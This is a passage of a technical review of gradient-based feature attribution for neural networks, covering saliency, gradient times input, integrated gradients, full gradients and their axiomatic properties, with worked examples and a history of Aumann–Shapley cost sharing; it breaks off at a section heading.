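# Theoretical properties of gradient-based feature attribution methods for neural networks

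## What a feature attribution is, and the terms needed to analyse one

Feature attribution divides one output of a machine-learning model among the numbers that went into it. Each of those numbers is a feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, the income on a loan application, or one coordinate of the vector that stands for a word. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input and returns a score for each feature. People usually display the scores as a heatmap over the image or as shading over the words. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as the features change. These methods take little computation, because the software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, and they work on a trained network without changing it.

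It is hard to test by experiment whether the scores are right. Suppose the heatmap for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf underneath it. The method may be wrong, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found no empirical test that could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the method. They instead used axioms, which are mathematical requirements that a method can be proved to meet or fail.

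### The attribution problem

The model is a function F that takes n features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a single number. A classifier has one output per class, and an attribution concerns one output at a time, such as the score for "butterfly". The baseline x′ is a second input that stands for the absence of the features. An attribution is a vector A(x, x′, F) with n entries, where Aᵢ is the score of feature i.

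Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The user can't remove a pixel from a network's input, so they have to choose values that represent absence, such as a black image for object recognition or an all-zero vector for a word. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average of the data, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input.

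Taken by itself this definition admits any rule at all, including one that scores features at random. Axioms narrow it down.

### Derivatives and the three formulas

The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ(x) is the rate at which F changes when feature i moves and all the others stay put. Formally, it is the limit of [F(x with h added to xᵢ) − F(x)] / h as h shrinks to zero. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives. Together they give the first-order Taylor approximation, which predicts F after a small step d = (d₁, …, dₙ) as if F were linear:

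F(x + d) ≈ F(x) + d₁·∂F/∂x₁(x) + … + dₙ·∂F/∂xₙ(x)

For F = x₁·x₂ at the point (2, 3), the partial derivatives are 3 and 2. If each feature increases by 0.1, the linear approximation gives a rise of 0.5, and the true rise is 0.51. If each increases by 1, the approximation gives 5, and the true rise is 6. The gradient describes F well near the point and less accurately further away.

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, defined the explanation of a two-class prediction as the gradient of the probability that the model gives to the positive class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers by way of the Taylor approximation. In a linear model, they reasoned, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but near one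 particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. The resulting score is the saliency of a feature:

Saliencyᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ(x), often in absolute value

Gradient times input multiplies the same derivative by the feature's distance from the baseline:

Gradient times inputᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

With a baseline of zero, the usual case, the first factor is simply the feature's value. Integrated gradients (IG) keeps that factor but replaces the single derivative with an average:

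IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and the integral is the average of the partial derivative along that line. In practice, programs approximate this integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value. With one point, placed at the input, the calculation reduces to gradient times input.

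Multiplying the derivative by xᵢ − x′ᵢ changes what the score measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a linear model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with one more dollar to place should put it in the second investment. But if x₁ is 100,000 dollars and x₂ is 1,000, gradient times input with a baseline of zero gives 105,000 and 10,000. These add up to the final capital of 115,000, and the first investment accounts for most of it. Ancona and colleagues call scores like the derivatives local, because they describe small changes around the input, and scores like gradient times input global, because they describe a feature's effect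 relative to a baseline. IG is also global, and on a linear model with a zero baseline it equals gradient times input, because the derivative is the same everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input.

### Five axioms

Five requirements recur throughout the theory.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason for wanting it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A₁ + … + Aₙ = F(x) − F(x′) | The scores account for the whole change in output, which gives their sizes a meaning. |
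| Linearity | A(aF + bG) = a·A(F) + b·A(G) for any models F, G and numbers a, b | The average of two models gets the average of their scores. |
| Dummy, or sensitivity(b) | If F does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ = 0 | A feature without any effect earns no credit. |
| Sensitivity(a) | If x and x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0 | Nothing else can have produced the change. |
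| Implementation invariance | If two networks give the same output for every input, they get the same scores | Training can reach one function through many sets of weights, and the explanation should not hang on which. |

Completeness is also called "summation to delta" or, in game theory, "efficiency". It matters most when the output is used as a quantity. If a model sets an insurance premium, scores that add up to the premium itemise it by feature. The exact total matters less for a classifier that only has to pick the top label. Dummy covers only features that F ignores at every possible input, so it does not cover a pixel that happens not to matter in one particular image.

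Some of the axioms overlap, though less than the literature sometimes suggests. Sundararajan and colleagues presented completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity(a), arguing that if only one feature has changed, the sum of the scores must be that feature's score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that this argument also requires unchanged features to score zero. IG meets this condition because its factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for unchanged features. A rule that always assigns all of F(x) − F(x′) to the last feature satisfies completeness but violates sensitivity(a) whenever a change in a different feature alone changes the output. Sarpong and Commey's survey still states the implication without the condition on unchanged features. The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity(a) wherever F has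 levelled off at the input.

### Analytic networks and ReLU networks

All of these formulas assume that the derivatives exist, and two kinds of network differ in this respect. An analytic function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series, which extends the approximation above to all higher powers, in a neighbourhood of every point. Networks built from weighted sums and smooth activations such as sigmoid or softplus are analytic, and remain so with a softmax output layer.

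A ReLU network uses the activation ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. If its other layers are affine (weighted sums plus a constant), the network divides the input space into many regions and is affine on each. Its gradient is constant inside a region and can jump at the border, and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The maximum of two numbers is also piecewise linear, since max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

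The borders take up no volume, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one, but the straight line that IG follows can run along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point on this line. A small increase in x₁ therefore raises the output, while a small decrease leaves it unchanged, so ∂F/∂x₁ does not exist anywhere on the line and IG has no value. Replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that can approximate it arbitrarily closely, avoids the problem. However, many theorems hold in their cleanest form only for analytic networks, and a separate argument is needed to establish whether they carry over to ReLU networks.

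### Interactions

Two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let F(both) be the output with both features at their input values, F(first only) the output with the second put back to its baseline, and so on. The interaction of the pair is

F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

The last term is there because each single-feature output already contains the baseline output, and subtracting both of them removes it once too often.

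The same subtraction can split a whole function into parts. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) works through the example F = a + b·x₁² + c·sin x₂ + d·x₁·x₂² with baseline (0, 0). At the baseline, F equals the constant part, a. Letting x₁ vary while x₂ stays at zero gives a + b·x₁², and subtracting the constant leaves b·x₁², the part that belongs to x₁ alone. Likewise, c·sin x₂ belongs to x₂ alone. When both features vary, subtracting these three parts from F leaves d·x₁·x₂².

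That remainder is a pure interaction, also called a synergy. A pure interaction is a function that depends on exactly the features in a group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. With more features, the procedure continues through triples and larger groups, subtracting the interactions already found for smaller groups. For n features there are 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that the split is unique once the baseline is fixed.

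Changing the baseline can change how a function splits into single-feature parts and interactions. Relative to (0, 0), the product x₁·x₂ is a pure interaction. Relative to (1, 0), it becomes x₂ + (x₁ − 1)·x₂, where the first term depends on x₂ alone and the second is an interaction that equals zero at the input (1, 1). Sarpong and Commey compute the IG scores for this input as (1/2, 1/2) under the first baseline and (0, 1) under the second. Both results are valid. Under the second baseline, x₁ scores zero because it already has its final value and only x₂ changes.

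### Monomials and the Shapley value

The simplest pure interactions are monomials, which are products of powers of features measured from the baseline, such as (x₁ − x′₁)·(x₂ − x′₂)². The degree of a monomial is the sum of its exponents, here 3. A power of one feature, such as (x₁ − x′₁)², is also a monomial but involves no interaction. The pure interaction x₁·sin x₂, with baseline (0, 0), is not a monomial, but its Taylor series is a sum of monomials, x₁·x₂ − x₁·x₂³/6 + …. Any analytic function can be written as such a sum near the baseline, which is why much of the theory concerns how a method scores monomials.

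The standard point of comparison for gradient-based scores is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Start with every feature at its baseline and switch the features to their input values one at a time, noting how much F changes at each switch. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all n! possible orders. For two features the first one receives

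½·[F(first only) − F(neither)] + ½·[F(both) − F(second only)]

With n features, the Shapley value weights the change that feature i produces after exactly the features in S by |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. It satisfies completeness because the successive changes in any order add up to F(x) − F(x′). The method uses no derivatives, only the values of F at inputs where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. There are 2ⁿ of these inputs, and even a small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. For networks with many input features, users therefore have to estimate the Shapley value from a sample of orders.

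### The running example

We use the function F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² as an example throughout, at the input x = (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), because it is small enough to check by hand. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses this formula to compare attribution methods. The values needed are F(0, 0) = 0, F(2, 0) = 2, F(0, 3) = 0 and F(2, 3) = 2 + 2·9 = 20. Changing only x₁ from its baseline therefore adds 2, changing only x₂ adds nothing, and the pair formula gives an interaction of 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18.

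Three of the axioms partly determine the scores for this function, which later sections compute for each method. By linearity, a method's scores for the function are the sums of its scores for x₁ and x₁·x₂². The term x₁ does not depend on x₂, so x₂ scores 0 for it by dummy, and x₁ scores the full 2 by completeness. For x₁·x₂², the axioms require only that the two scores add up to 18.

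## The gradient and gradient times input, from 2010

An early test of the gradient as an explanation came from drug development, where chemists already knew some of what makes a compound cause mutations in DNA. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, published in a journal in 2010, Baehrens and colleagues described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 of the compounds to predict whether a compound causes mutations. The classifier's predicted probability varies smoothly with the input, and they computed its gradient for each of the other 4,512 compounds.

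Chemists already knew that ten of the 142 substructures cause mutations and five protect against them. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 by their average partial derivative. Nine of the ten harmful substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The remaining harmful substructure came 81st, and very few compounds in the data contained it. The gradients for individual compounds also showed an exception that a single ranking would hide. Epoxides usually make a compound mutagenic, but they don't have this effect in steroids. Among the compounds that contained an epoxide, its partial derivative was slightly below zero in almost all the steroids and positive in almost all the others.

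Images come with no such list of right answers, but one can check whether a saliency map finds the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes and entered them in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet image recognition challenge. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image, using a network trained only on class labels. The winner, which could also train on object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. Saliency therefore carries some information about where the object is, although a separate step that grouped pixels by colour also contributed to the result.

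Gradient times input followed a few years later. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found that multiplying the gradient by the input made saliency maps look substantially better. They explained that, by the first-order Taylor approximation, setting feature i to zero lowers the output by about xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ, so the product estimates how much the output would fall without the feature. They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, reduces to gradient times input if all activations are piecewise linear and the calculation includes the bias terms (the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums).

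### What the two scores get right

As in the investment example, both scores are exact for a linear model, and gradient times input is the change in output that a feature produces regardless of the other features' values. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people routinely inspect these products of coefficient and feature value when debugging linear models. Gradient times input extends this practice to neural networks.

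For any other differentiable model, the gradient still accurately describes the effect of very small changes, and it needs no baseline. Both scores also satisfy linearity because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives, dummy because the derivative is zero for a feature that F does not depend on, and implementation invariance because the derivative depends only on the function. Taking absolute values breaks linearity, because F and −F then have the same saliency, but their sum is zero everywhere and has a saliency of zero.

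The gradient describes the effect of small changes, but users often want to know about larger ones. For example, a chemist who adds a substructure to a compound increases the count of that substructure by one.

### Saturation

A feature can have a large effect on the output and a derivative of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with one input and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In a network with a single input x, the output may rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stay at 1, a levelling-off called saturation. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the feature raises the output by 1. But the derivative at x = 2 is 0, so gradient times input is 2·0 = 0, which violates both sensitivity(a) and completeness. The derivative is still correct for small changes, since moving x from 2 to 2.1 has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients avoids the zero score here by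 averaging the derivative over the line from 0 to 2.

Baehrens and colleagues had already acknowledged that the gradient can be zero at the centre of a cluster of data points, because the probability of the cluster's class can reach its maximum there. They proposed using second derivatives, which show the direction in which the probability falls fastest, but these also vanish where the function is completely flat.

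In a network, an inactive ReLU is enough to cause this. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network with two inputs whose output is 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0) and 0.1 at (−1, −1). The output drops because a ReLU has switched off, which makes both derivatives zero. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. Gradient times input missed one of them, GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation at a reference input.

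In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested how common saturation is in a large network, using a 22-layer image classifier and 30 random ImageNet images. They brightened each image from black to normal by multiplying its pixel values by a number that rose from 0 to 1, and recorded the score of the top class. The score levelled off for all 30 images, and for most of them by about a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax, the final step that turns class scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, also levelled off, so the softmax alone does not explain the saturation. The activations of intermediate layers levelled off too.

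In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the network gave a photograph of a reflex camera the right label with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the label evidently did not depend on them. At full brightness the gradients were close to zero everywhere. Because a heatmap rescales the scores for display, it then shows differences between very small numbers.

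### Features at zero

Multiplying by the input can also give a feature zero attribution when its gradient is not zero. For F = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 0), with baseline (0, 0), the partial derivatives are 0 and 1. The gradient shows that the output would rise if x₂ did. Gradient times input does not show this, because it gives 1·0 = 0 for x₁ and 0·1 = 0 for x₂.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so there is no change to divide between the features, and IG and the Shapley value also give two zeros. But the scores don't help a user who wants to know what is keeping the output at 0. More generally, gradient times input always gives a feature at its baseline value a score of zero. With a black baseline, black pixels therefore score zero even if the network recognises an object by its dark parts.

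### Euler's theorem and the size of the total

The running example, F = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3), shows the opposite error. The partial derivatives are

∂F/∂x₁ = 1 + x₂² = 10 and ∂F/∂x₂ = 2·x₁·x₂ = 12

so the saliencies are (10, 12), and gradient times input gives (20, 36), in agreement with the general formula that Baniecki and colleagues list for this function. The scores add up to 56. The output has risen by only 20.

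The excess has two causes. First, the score for x₂ is 36, but setting x₂ to zero lowers the output by only 18, because the slope of a square at the input is twice its average slope from zero. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 20 to 0, which matches its score of 20 because F is linear in x₁. Second, even the true losses, 20 and 18, add up to 38, because setting either feature to zero removes the interaction of 18, so it is counted twice.

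A theorem of Euler's gives the total directly. A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number t multiplies its output by tᵏ:

F(t·x) = tᵏ·F(x)

Differentiate both sides with respect to t. By the chain rule, the left side becomes the sum of xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at t·x, and the right side becomes k·tᵏ⁻¹·F(x). Setting t = 1 gives

x₁·∂F/∂x₁(x) + … + xₙ·∂F/∂xₙ(x) = k·F(x)

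The left side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores for a baseline of zero. In the running example, the terms x₁ and x₁·x₂² have degrees 1 and 3, and they equal 2 and 18 at the input. Differentiation is linear, so the scores sum to 1·2 + 3·18 = 56.

The same reasoning applies to any analytic function whose Taylor series around the baseline converges at the input. Gradient times input multiplies the degree-k part of the series by k, while completeness would require multiplying every part except the constant by 1. If the parts have different signs, a score can have the wrong sign. For example, at x = 0.8 the output of F = x − x² is 0.16, up from 0 at the baseline, but the derivative is −0.6 and the score is −0.48. For a function of degree 0, whose output does not change when its inputs are rescaled, the scores add up to zero, which matters for the normalisation layers in transformers.

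### Networks without bias terms

Completeness holds for k = 1, which is the degree of ReLU networks without bias terms. Multiplying the inputs of such a network by a positive t multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by t. Since ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z), the layer's output is also multiplied by t. The same is true of each later layer, so F(t·x) = t·F(x). Gradient times input therefore satisfies completeness for these networks with a baseline of zero, where the output is also zero.

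Its gradient times input is also equal to its integrated gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this as a case of a more general result. If F is homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1, its partial derivatives are homogeneous of degree k − 1, so on the line from zero to the input

∂F/∂xᵢ(t·x) = tᵏ⁻¹·∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

The average of tᵏ⁻¹ over t from 0 to 1 is 1/k, so IG equals gradient times input divided by k. For k = 1 the two are identical, because the gradient is constant from zero to the input. The output then grows in proportion to t along that line, so it does not saturate there.

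The result also covers leaky ReLU, average and max pooling, convolutions and skip connections, because they scale in the same way as plain ReLU layers. It does not cover the softmax, so F has to be a logit, the score of one class before the softmax.

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without bias terms, and measured how much gradient times input differed from a numerical approximation of IG. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

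| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Mean relative difference from IG with biases | Mean relative difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining differences in the last column come from approximating IG numerically. In the ordinary networks, the two methods give largely unrelated scores. Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, and Hesse and colleagues advise checking the effect on accuracy for each new model, since a network without biases must output zero for a zero input.

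### Bias terms and full gradients

The saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has two bias terms, and without them it could not level off. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, worked out exactly how much of the output the biases account for. They treat each bias bⱼ as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Counting these inputs, the ReLU network has no biases left, so it has degree 1 and Euler's theorem gives

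F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂F/∂bⱼ

The first sum is gradient times input, and the second is what gradient times input leaves out. Srinivas and Fleuret call the input gradient together with the terms bⱼ·∂F/∂bⱼ the full gradient. Batch normalisation shifts activations by averages stored during training. In networks that use it, the biases have to include these shifts, which Srinivas and Fleuret found are often much larger than the ordinary bias terms.

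The saturating function can be written as a − ReLU(b − x) with a = b = 1. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the derivative of the output is 0 with respect to x and b, and 1 with respect to a. The full gradient assigns 0 to the input, 1 to a and 0 to b, which add up to the output of 1. At x = 0.5 the ReLU is on, and the full gradient assigns 0.5 to the input, 1 to a and −1 to b, which add up to the output of 0.5.

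The credits sum exactly to the output, but some now go to the network's parameters rather than to the features the user asked about. The credit each bias receives also depends on how the network is built. The function x − ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for every x, but its only bias is the −1 inside the ReLU. At x = 2 that bias receives the whole credit of 1, whereas in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) the credit goes to the constant 1 added at the end. Full gradients therefore fail implementation invariance for the bias part, although the input part still satisfies it.

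Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a list of scores for the features alone can't do the same job. They require the scores to stay fixed within each region where the network is affine, as the gradient does, and to determine the output when combined with the input. Within a region, F is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, which has n + 1 parameters, and n scores are too few to encode them, provided that the scores vary continuously with the parameters. So a method that satisfies completeness has to let its scores vary inside a region. In one of their examples, the output is 3x₁ + x₂ whenever both features exceed 1, and x₁ + 3x₂ when neither does. From a baseline of zero, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The ranking of the features flips, though x₁ has three times the slope of x₂ at both inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counterintuitive, but one should expect it from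 scores that reflect the whole path from the baseline, since two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has the larger slope.

For convolutional networks, the bias terms have positions in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale them, enlarge them to the size of the image and add them to gradient times input. The resulting heatmap, called FullGrad, is no longer exact. It also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, as the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes. Blacking out the lowest-scoring pixels of ImageNet images changed the output of a VGG-16 network less with FullGrad's scores than with those of the plain gradient, IG or two other methods. When Srinivas and Fleuret removed the highest-scoring pixels instead, several methods looked about as good as random choice, because scattered black pixels disrupt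 the network's output wherever they are.

### Logits and probabilities

All the arguments so far take the output F as given. A classifier offers a choice, because it computes a logit f₁, …, f_C for each of its C classes and then turns them into probabilities with the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Researchers often use these methods to explain a logit. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) object that a classifier's output probabilities do not determine the gradients of its logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

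For example, suppose two classes have logits f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0. The gradient of f₁ is (1, 0). Adding g = 100·x₂ to both logits gives x₁ + 100·x₂ and 100·x₂, and the gradient of the first logit becomes (1, 100). The heatmap then shows x₂ as a hundred times more important than x₁, although x₂ has no effect on any probability. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because the two networks compute different logits. Each gradient is correct for its logit, but the predicted class depends on both logits.

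Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with a special case in 2016. A neuron that feeds into all the logits with the same weight doesn't affect the softmax output, so they removed its score by subtracting the average weight across classes from each class's weight. In the example above, subtracting the average of the two logits from the first leaves x₁/2, which removes the false credit to x₂.

Taking the gradient of a probability removes the ambiguity as well. The derivative of the softmax is

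∂pᵢ/∂xₖ = pᵢ·(∂fᵢ/∂xₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ·∂fⱼ/∂xₖ)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, any ∂g/∂xₖ added to every logit's derivative cancels inside the brackets. However, the gradient of a probability saturates more than the gradient of a logit. With two classes, the formula becomes p₁·(1 − p₁) times the derivative of f₁ − f₂. The factor p₁·(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when p₁ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p₁ is 0.99. It is the same for all features, so it doesn't change a rescaled heatmap, but it makes the size of the scores less useful. The difference between two logits avoids both problems. It equals log(pᵢ/pⱼ), so adding g does not affect it, and the softmax does not flatten it. However, the user has to choose a class to compare with.

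Gradients of probabilities are not fully reliable either. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the gradient of the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, can differ greatly between models with nearly the same loss. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1,000,000·x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its derivative by up to 1,000.

The choice between logits and probabilities matters in practice as well as in theory. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs may produce models with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients. In the tests of *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods gave considerably different results for logits and probabilities, and localisation was better with logits. Better localisation does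 not answer the logit-shift objection, because the objection concerns what the scores mean and nobody claims that ordinary training produces the worst case.

### Do large gradients mark the features that a model uses?

Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary image classifiers often trace the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because they contain information about what the images of a class look like, which is different from what the model uses to tell classes apart. One can read exp(fᵢ(x)) as proportional to the probability density of images x within class i. The gradient of the logit then points towards images that are more typical of the class.

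To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret added a term to the training objective that brings this implied density closer to the density of the real images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, and training that pushed the densities apart had the opposite effect. Bringing the densities closer also lowered the network's accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. They conclude that tests that delete pixels and record the drop in a logit also measure the implied density, and recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead.

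Shah, Jain and Netrapalli examined the question in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), using images where they knew which pixels carried the label. Each image in their BlockMNIST dataset has a top and a bottom block. One block contains a handwritten digit, which determines the label, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for all labels. The digit is on top in some images and at the bottom in others. In networks with ordinary training, the gradients were large on both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the gradients no longer highlighted the pattern. Shah and colleagues use the term feature leakage when the gradient for one image highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

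They also proved, for networks with one hidden layer and a simplified version of the dataset, that the gradient does not single out the coordinates that carry the signal in the given input. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, but their experiments on ordinary image datasets gave similar results. They kept only the pixels with the largest or the smallest gradients, retrained the network on those pixels and compared the accuracies. Networks with ordinary training could fail this test badly, while networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors, passed it. The derivative is still correct when a feature leaks, since a digit-like change in the empty block may well change the output, but it is a mistake to read the map as a list of the evidence in this image.

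## Integrated gradients, from cost sharing in 1974 to neural networks in 2017

Economists studied a version of this problem long before it arose for neural networks. A supplier often can't say what each of its customers costs, because serving them together costs more or less than serving them separately. The marginal cost of a customer is the derivative of the total cost with respect to that customer's quantity. If the supplier charges each customer their marginal cost per unit, the charges usually don't add up to the total cost, just as gradient-times-input attributions don't generally add up to the change in output.

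Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, give an example with two depots that each hold 20 units of a good and two destinations that each need 20. The transport costs per unit are:

| | To destination 1 | To destination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From depot 1 | 10 | 15 |
| From depot 2 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The cheapest plan supplies destination 1 from depot 2, for 20,000, and destination 2 from depot 1, for 300. If each destination paid for its own deliveries, destination 1 would pay nearly all of the 20,300, although it is cheaper to reach than destination 2 from either depot. The marginal costs are 1,000 per unit for destination 1 and 1,005 for destination 2. Charging these prices would sensibly make destination 1 pay less per unit, but the supplier would collect 40,100, almost twice the total cost.

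### The Aumann–Shapley solution

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the mathematics behind a solution in 1974, in their book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*. They extended the Shapley value to games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. To apply this to costs, imagine all the goods in one heap and treat every tiny portion of the heap as a player. When the portions join in a random order, the part that has already joined contains the goods in the same proportions as the whole heap. Production therefore grows evenly from nothing to the full quantities x, and at every stage each good pays its current marginal cost. Its price per unit is the average of these marginal costs:

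Priceᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(t·x) dt

Multiplying the price by the quantity xᵢ gives the good's share of the total cost. This share has the same formula as IG with a baseline of zero.

In the depot example, demand grows along the line (20t, 20t). Depot 1 can supply everything until t = ½, so the marginal costs are 10 and 15 until then. After that, every extra unit draws on depot 2, and the marginal costs are 1,000 and 1,005. The averages are 505 and 510, so the destinations pay 10,100 and 10,200, a total of exactly 20,300. Destination 2 pays slightly more, as expected from the table.

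*Internal Telephone Billing Rates* (Billera, Heath and Raanan, 1978) first used Aumann-Shapley prices to bill the many small users of a service that an organisation buys in bulk, and applied them to Cornell University's telephone bills. In 1982, *Allocation of Shared Costs* (Billera and Heath) derived the same prices from four desirable properties of a cost allocation, and Mirman and Tauman independently found a similar derivation. These derivations let economists justify the prices in economic terms, without reference to games, as the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (1988) explains.

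### From costs to neural networks

Cost sharing assumes that demand starts at zero and that higher demand never lowers the cost. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, dropped both assumptions. They considered the change in any function's value from one point to another, divided that change among the function's variables, and allowed negative shares.

Their main example is a firm that buys parts abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Suppose the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of 86. The Aumann–Shapley method multiplies each change by the derivative's average along the straight line between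 the two points. This gives about 8.6 for the amount, 62.3 for the price and 15.1 for the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

Sun and Sundararajan reject the alternative of solving two ordinary cost-sharing problems and subtracting the shares for the initial values from those for the final values. They object that this describes a change from the initial values down to zero and then up to the final values. For F = x₁·x₂ and a change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), subtracting the shares gives ½ to each variable, although x₂ has not changed. Using the straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 1) gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

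Sundararajan, Taly and Yan brought the method to deep networks in 2016. In the photograph of a reflex camera described earlier, the gradients at full brightness were nearly zero and mostly lay off the camera. In the darkest copies of the image, the gradients were much larger and the most important pixels lay on the camera. This suggested adding up the gradients over the whole range of brightness. In a test on 150 images, blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest IG scores, about 10% of each image, lowered the class score more than blacking out those with the largest gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the altered images look unnatural, so the score may drop only because the network was not trained on images like them.

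The 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues started from the axioms. Plain gradients fail sensitivity(a), DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance, and IG satisfies both. The paper also applied IG to networks for images, text and chemistry. In one chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. This revealed a fault in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

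### Why the scores add up

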